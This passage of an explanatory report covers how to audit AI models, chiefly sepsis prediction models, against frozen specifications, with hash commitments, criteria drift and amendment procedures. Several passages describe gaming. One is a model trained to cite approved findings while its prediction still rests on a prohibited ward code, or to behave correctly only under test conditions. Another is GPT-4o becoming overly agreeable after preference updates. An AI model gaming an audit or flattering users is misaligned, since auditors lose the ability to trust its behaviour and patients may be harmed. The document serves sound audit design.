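- Models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers presumed that all of them were human, since the reviews predate widely available language models. A setup counted as p-hacked if it labeled at least 3% as AI-written.
- Models judged on which of two consecutive days a person had eaten fewer calories. The second day should have been lower about half the time, so a setup counted as p-hacked if it picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

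Researchers tried 11 setups on 20 models from four companies, varying the prompt, the settings and whether the model received items one at a time or in batches. When a setup produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next model 73.9% of the time in the first task and 72.7% in the second. The researchers also followed their own protocol, registering the plan on March 25, 2026, and testing the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20. Of the seven setups that had produced false results on the previous model, six did not do so on Grok 4.20.

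Luck could account for much of the result in the calorie task, which used 100 pairs of days. A model that guessed at random would have about a 31% chance of picking the second day at least 53 times, so a setup that had succeeded by luck would fail on the next model about 69% of the time. That is close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues found. The protocol is still useful, because p-hacking often exploits luck, but the figure is weak evidence that a prompt with a real bias would stop working on a new model.

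Waiting for a new model removes lucky results and quirks of the old model, but it doesn't fix a test that leaves out relevant cases. For example, an audit that swaps insurance status only in records with normal lactate can miss an effect at high lactate in the new model, just as it did in the old one.

If the developer helps write the specification, its staff may already have seen results from a model that the public can't use yet, so the protocol works best when outsiders write the specification. The protocol also can't help a hospital decide about the model it already uses, though the hospital could register a plan for the vendor's next update.

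### What a hash proves

An auditor may want to freeze a specification without publishing it, because a developer who knew the exact tests could train the model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria against such gaming. With a cryptographic hash, the auditor can keep the specification secret and still prove later that nobody has changed it.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. A widely used one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a tolerance from 0.5 to 5.0 gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it impractical to find a second file with the same code. An auditor can use it as follows:

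1. The experts finish the specification and add a long random string at the end.
2. The auditor computes the hash and publishes it where an independent party records the date, such as a public registry.
3. The auditor runs the tests.
4. The auditor publishes the specification, including the random string.
5. Anyone can compute the hash of the published file and compare it with the earlier code.

If the two codes match, the file existed in exactly this form on the recorded date. The random string prevents guessing. Five inputs with four possible roles each allow only 4⁵ = 1,024 assignments, so without the string, a developer who knew the rest of the document could hash every version and see which one matched.

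The date must be independent because authors can alter the dates that their own computers attach to a file, and usually those in a project's version history as well. They could also publish hashes of ten specifications and later reveal only the one that the model passed. A registry can prevent this by listing all of an audit's entries together, so that readers can ask about any that remain secret.

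Even with a reliable date, a hash doesn't show what the authors knew when they wrote the specification. They could run the model on Monday, write a specification on Tuesday that the model passes, and publish the hash on Wednesday. The hash would correctly show that the specification existed on Wednesday.

Dong discloses a similar problem in the audit project, where one analysis had a registration dated a day after the researchers had computed its result and saved it in the project's version history. The registration falsely stated that it predated the result. Dong has withdrawn it and treats the analysis as unregistered. An earlier amendment had fixed the basic method in advance, but not several of the comparisons.

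A hash of the late registration would have been valid. To detect the problem, a reader needs to know when both the registration and the result appeared. The project's auditing software helps with this by logging every request made through it to a model. It also issues a receipt that ties each passing verdict to particular versions of the work and the auditor's rulebook. If someone changed the rulebook afterwards, the new version wouldn't match the receipt. But an auditor could first run the model from another account, and the log wouldn't include those requests.

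### Conditions for freezing to work

An audit plan has to fix more than the roles of the inputs. For the ward code, a frozen plan might contain the following constructed entries:

| What the plan fixes | Entry for the ward code | Excuse it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Prohibited, because codes are local and repeat the staff's earlier judgment | "The ward is a fair sign of how ill a patient is" |
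| Test | In 2,000 listed records, replace the code with every other code the hospital uses, and change nothing else | "A different test shows a smaller effect" |
| Threshold | A change in risk of more than 0.5 percentage points in any record is a violation | "Four points is too small to matter" |
| Exclusions | Leave out only records with no ward code, and repeat a failed request once | "Those patients were unusual" |

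The plan also has to identify the model version and its settings. Otherwise, a developer whose model failed could keep submitting slightly different versions until one passed.

The people who write the plan should not have seen the correct answers or the model's outputs on the test records. If the model is public, nobody can prove that they haven't. The auditor can make a breach less likely by recruiting experts who have no stake in the result, drawing the test records only after the experts have finished, and asking everyone to disclose which models they have already tried. The auditor can still run pilot tests with an older model or a separate set of records.

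Auditors also have to publish departures from the plan, with the date, the reason and the results under both the original and changed plans. Someone outside the audit should then compare the report with the plan, since the medical journals evidently didn't do this reliably. Dates need particular care. Dong numbered the project's amendments and recorded what the researchers knew when they made each one, but saved two of them late, one together with the test items it was supposed to govern and the other after two pilot readings.

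Some excuses turn out to be correct, so the report should include both results. In another of Dong's studies, the researchers built 74 sets of scientific results that were meant to be free of faults. The auditor objected to 12 of them, a false alarm rate of 16% by the original labels. The plan required the researchers to read every such objection, and they found that 8 of the 12 identified real mistakes they had made when building the sets. The other 4 objections were wrong, which is 5% of the 74.

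## When should a frozen specification be changed?

Freezing a specification assumes that experts know which criteria they want before they see what a model does. But many people work out their criteria by grading outputs, so a specification written beforehand may contain mistakes that its writers would have noticed after grading a few cases.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for language model outputs, and had nine experienced developers try it for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. The developers graded some of these answers as good or bad while EvalGen turned their criteria into checks.

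Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing answers that only partly met this rule, both decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Another developer couldn't decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

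Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. They doubt more time would have helped, because the developers were adapting their criteria to one particular model's behavior. They compare this to courts, whose standards never fully settle because new cases keep arriving.

That conclusion is too strong for a study of nine people who spent less than an hour on a task that most of them had not chosen. The two kinds of drift have different implications for freezing. A developer who notices a new type of error has learned something about the task. A developer who relaxes a rule from "all" to "most" may have realized that it was too strict, or may have lowered the standard to fit the model, which freezing is supposed to prevent. The study gives no way to tell which of these reasons was behind the change.

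The developers' criteria also described good outputs rather than legitimate inputs, which are what a reference specification describes. Physicians know from medicine that lactate matters and don't need to read a model's predictions to learn it, so they should find it easier to write the lactate row beforehand.

### What experts can write beforehand

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria for answering three requests in their field, such as a request for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease. They then read three models' answers to each request and revised their criteria. Ten lay users and five language models did the same.

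The experts wrote detailed criteria before they saw any answers. One dietitian, for example, required that any recommended cereal contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber. Many of the criteria they added after seeing answers concerned presentation. The dietitians wrote no criteria beforehand about whether an answer was understandable, but wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards. Some additions were more substantial. One dietitian prohibited the paleo diet and carb cycling only after a model had recommended them for weight loss.

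Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are real improvements or a form of overfitting, in which people tailor their criteria to the answers in front of them. All three groups wrote more criteria about features the answers already had. But the researchers asked everyone to revise, and no comparison group revised without seeing answers, so some of the changes may have come just from people reconsidering their criteria.

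People's judgments can change even when the material doesn't. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. The average rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance, so most of the instability came from individual inconsistency rather than a shared change of standards. The importance researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed stable. This is fairly reassuring for reference specifications, because they record what should count and don't depend on one expert's score for one case.

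### Freezing a judge's notes

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested a different kind of freezing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged which of two answers was better for 1,500 pairs with known human preferences, 500 each from the datasets HelpSteer3, FeedbackQA and CoVal. Each model judged every pair in both orders with each of four methods, for a total of 24,000 judgments. The table shows how often the models agreed with the human preference.

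| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: explain and choose | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Structured: list criteria and evidence, then choose with the answers in view | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Evidence lock: write notes on both answers, then choose from the notes alone | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Pointwise lock: write notes on each answer separately, then choose from the notes alone | 67.3% | 69.2% |

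The evidence lock reduced agreement by 4.3 percentage points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5 compared with the structured method. It also did worse than ordinary judging on all three datasets with both judges. Reversing the order of the answers changed the verdict more often than it did with the structured method, by 9.5 points for Claude and 8.0 for GPT-5.

This experiment does not show that freezing an expert's specification makes judgments worse. Singh froze the notes a judge wrote on each case after reading the answers. A reference specification instead contains general rules that experts write before the test, and an auditor who applies them can still read the whole record. The evidence lock also removed the original question and added a second call to the model, so Singh can't say which change caused the loss.

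The results suggest that notes can leave out details that matter to a later decision. Auditors should therefore keep the full patient records and model outputs along with their notes, so that another panel can reassess a disputed verdict. Singh similarly recommends using the notes to help the judge, but not to replace the original answers.

### How a specification becomes unsuitable

A frozen specification may need to change when medical knowledge changes. A specification for estimating kidney function could have required race as an input in 2009 and prohibited it after 2021. In 2016, an international task force redefined sepsis around organ failure and dropped the SIRS criteria, so a specification based on SIRS would have needed a review. Experts can set a review date when they freeze the specification, which lets them update it without waiting for a model to fail.

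Some cases fall outside the specification because nobody thought of them. The constructed sepsis table requires the predicted risk to rise as temperature moves away from normal. But some patients in intensive care are connected to a machine that circulates their blood outside the body and controls its temperature, which can hide a fever. Giving temperature less weight for these patients would be reasonable, but it would violate the specification. The auditor can classify such a patient as outside the specification, but should do so without knowing the model's output, so that inconvenient results can't be dismissed as exceptions.

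Publishing a specification also lets developers train a model to satisfy the test without following the rules. Suppose a hospital scores explanations by how many approved findings they cite. A developer could train the model to mention temperature and lactate every time, while its prediction still depended on the ward code. Swap tests would expose this, but a developer who knew the exact swaps could train for those. The model might learn to ignore the ward-code field and infer the ward from the nurses' names instead.

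The specification is meant to get a model to use lactate and ignore the ward through training. It is a problem if the model does so only under test conditions. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring how AI agents adapt to their evaluators, warns that repeated feedback from even a well-calibrated evaluator can cause unwanted adaptation. Zhang and colleagues point to a related failure in GPT-4o, which became too agreeable after updates based on a fixed set of preference data.

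Sealing part of a specification makes it harder for developers to train a model specifically to pass the audit. The auditor can publish the roles and the reasons for them, since developers need to know the rules, but keep some of the test records and swaps secret until after the audit. Publishing a hash of the sealed part lets others check that nobody changed it. If the auditor randomly divides equally difficult tests into published and sealed sets, and the model passes 98% of the published ones but only 80% of the sealed ones, the developer has probably trained it for the published tests. Developers also learn from each result on the sealed tests, so auditors have to replace those tests.

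### Making an amendment

Much of the learning that Shankar and colleagues observed can happen before the freeze. Experts can study a pilot set of records with an older model's outputs, and use it only to write the specification. One of the nine developers suggested that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar procedure for grading AI agents, in which software searches for the best grading instructions on one set of cases, freezes the wording and applies it to new cases. But a pilot won't reveal every problem a newer model might have, so experts still need a way to amend the specification.

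Each version should include a number, a date, the reason for every change and what the experts had seen when they made it. A good reason would justify the change even if nobody had tested the model. New research, a change in the task or a plain mistake in the document can qualify, but the fact that the model used an input and was right does not.

Sometimes the audit reveals an input that the experts forgot. They can still judge it without knowing how the model used it. *XAI-REFINE* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this when searching the scientific literature. Its system does almost the opposite of freezing, because it identifies the patterns that a model uses to estimate age from brain scans, checks them against published research, and retrains the model where the two conflict. But it hides the direction of each pattern during the search. If the model treats a brain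 connection as strengthening with age, the system searches only for how that connection changes with age, which makes it less likely to look for confirmation.

An auditor could ask experts the same kind of neutral question. The question would still reveal which input had attracted attention, so the auditor should mix it with questions about inputs the model ignores. The experts also shouldn't know whether their answer would help the model pass. In *SkillCoach* (2026), a language model compared original and revised grading rubrics on 50 new cases and was told to ignore whether the agents had succeeded at their tasks.

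The auditor should report tests planned under the original specification as confirmatory and analyses prompted by the results as exploratory. An amended rule needs a confirmatory test on new cases, because the cases that suggested it can't provide independent support.

Comparing models also requires using the same version of the specification for all of them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports scores for the same 270 conversations under four versions of a rubric. Under every version, scores declined at GPT-4o, by 0.13 to 0.30 points, and improved at GPT-4.1, by 2.30 to 2.51 points. But a model close to a pass mark could have passed under one version and failed under another.

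If a language model does the grading, the auditor also has to check that it follows the amendment. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for medical conversations from HealthBench while leaving the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 16.8% of the pairs in the Gemma set and 32.2% in the LLaMA set did. An auditor could therefore amend a rule and still get verdicts based on the old one.

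The opposite problem occurs when the grader changes but the rules don't. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this by telling a grader to pick the lower score whenever two seem to fit. Regrading a fixed set of old answers after each update helps an auditor distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the model under test.

### Clinical trials and medical devices

Researchers can amend a clinical trial's protocol after the trial starts, for example to admit older patients. An ethics committee normally has to approve the amendment first, unless participants face an immediate danger. Readers should trust a change to the main outcome much more if it was made before researchers knew how the treatment groups compared, because it can't have been a response to the drug's results. The neutral questions described above give an audit some of the same protection.

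The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, can authorize planned changes to AI devices in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the intended changes and the methods for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the methods and meets the performance criteria in the plan.

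One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan allows the manufacturer to make the system faster if its accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster with equivalent accuracy needs no new application, but a version for a different dose of the accompanying imaging drug does, because the plan doesn't cover that change. Healthcare Dive describes an example closer to the sepsis model, in which a manufacturer retrains an intensive-care alarm to reduce false alarms without making it less sensitive.

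These plans keep the criteria fixed while the model changes. Amending a specification changes the criteria instead, so it is more like a manufacturer changing the plan itself. The manufacturer generally has to submit a new application, and the FDA recommends including a summary of the changes and a marked-up copy. This keeps the manufacturer from relaxing its criteria on its own after a bad result. Developers shouldn't be able to approve amendments to their own audits either.

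The criteria in these examples concern performance, so a hospital that cares which evidence the system uses would have to repeat its own tests after every update, even one the FDA's plan allowed.

### A worked example: the platelet count

Suppose the sepsis model complies with all five rows of the constructed table, which is version 1.0 of the specification. The audit plan also includes an exploratory search of 40 unlisted inputs. In that search, lowering a patient's platelet count from 250 to 80 billion per liter, with nothing else changed, raises the predicted risk by an average of 6 percentage points.

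Platelets help blood to clot, and their number often falls in sepsis. But the specification gives them no role, so the auditor reports that platelet count looked important without calling this a pass or a violation. The finding could also be a fluke. If 40 unimportant inputs each had an independent 5% chance of looking important, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did.

The auditor then asks five experts about ten laboratory values, without saying which ones the model uses. All five consider a low platelet count legitimate evidence of sepsis. They also check two possible objections:

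- The model might be responding to the staff's suspicion, as it could with a lactate order. This is unlikely, because hospitals measure platelets in routine blood tests and the auditor changed only the value.
- The count might be part of the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Some definitions of sepsis do include low platelets, so the experts confirm that the test measures the count before the patient meets the definition.

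The experts permit the input but don't require it, because chemotherapy and liver disease can also lower the count. In version 1.1, they add a row that sets no minimum effect and lets a lower count reduce the predicted risk by at most 1 percentage point. They set this tolerance before the auditor tests all six rows on 2,000 new records.

| Part of the report | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
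|---|---|---|
| Specification | Version 1.0, March 1 | Version 1.1, April 12, with version 1.0 attached |
| Confirmatory result | Complies with all five listed rows | Complies with all six rows on the new records |
| Platelet count | Unlisted; exploratory search found an average rise of 6 points | Permitted; average rise of 5 points on the new records |
| Reason for the change | None; the experts have not yet reviewed the input | All five experts accepted the input without knowing how the model used it |
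| Status of the first finding | Exploratory, neither a pass nor a violation | The same, with a link to the later test |

The second report should not claim that the model complied with version 1.1 from the start. If the risk had fallen by more than 1 point for some of the new patients, the auditor would have had to record a violation, even though the experts had accepted platelets as evidence.

The amendment doesn't disadvantage older models that ignore platelets, because the input is only permitted. If the experts had required it, a hospital comparing the new model with one that had passed under version 1.0 would need to retest the older model.
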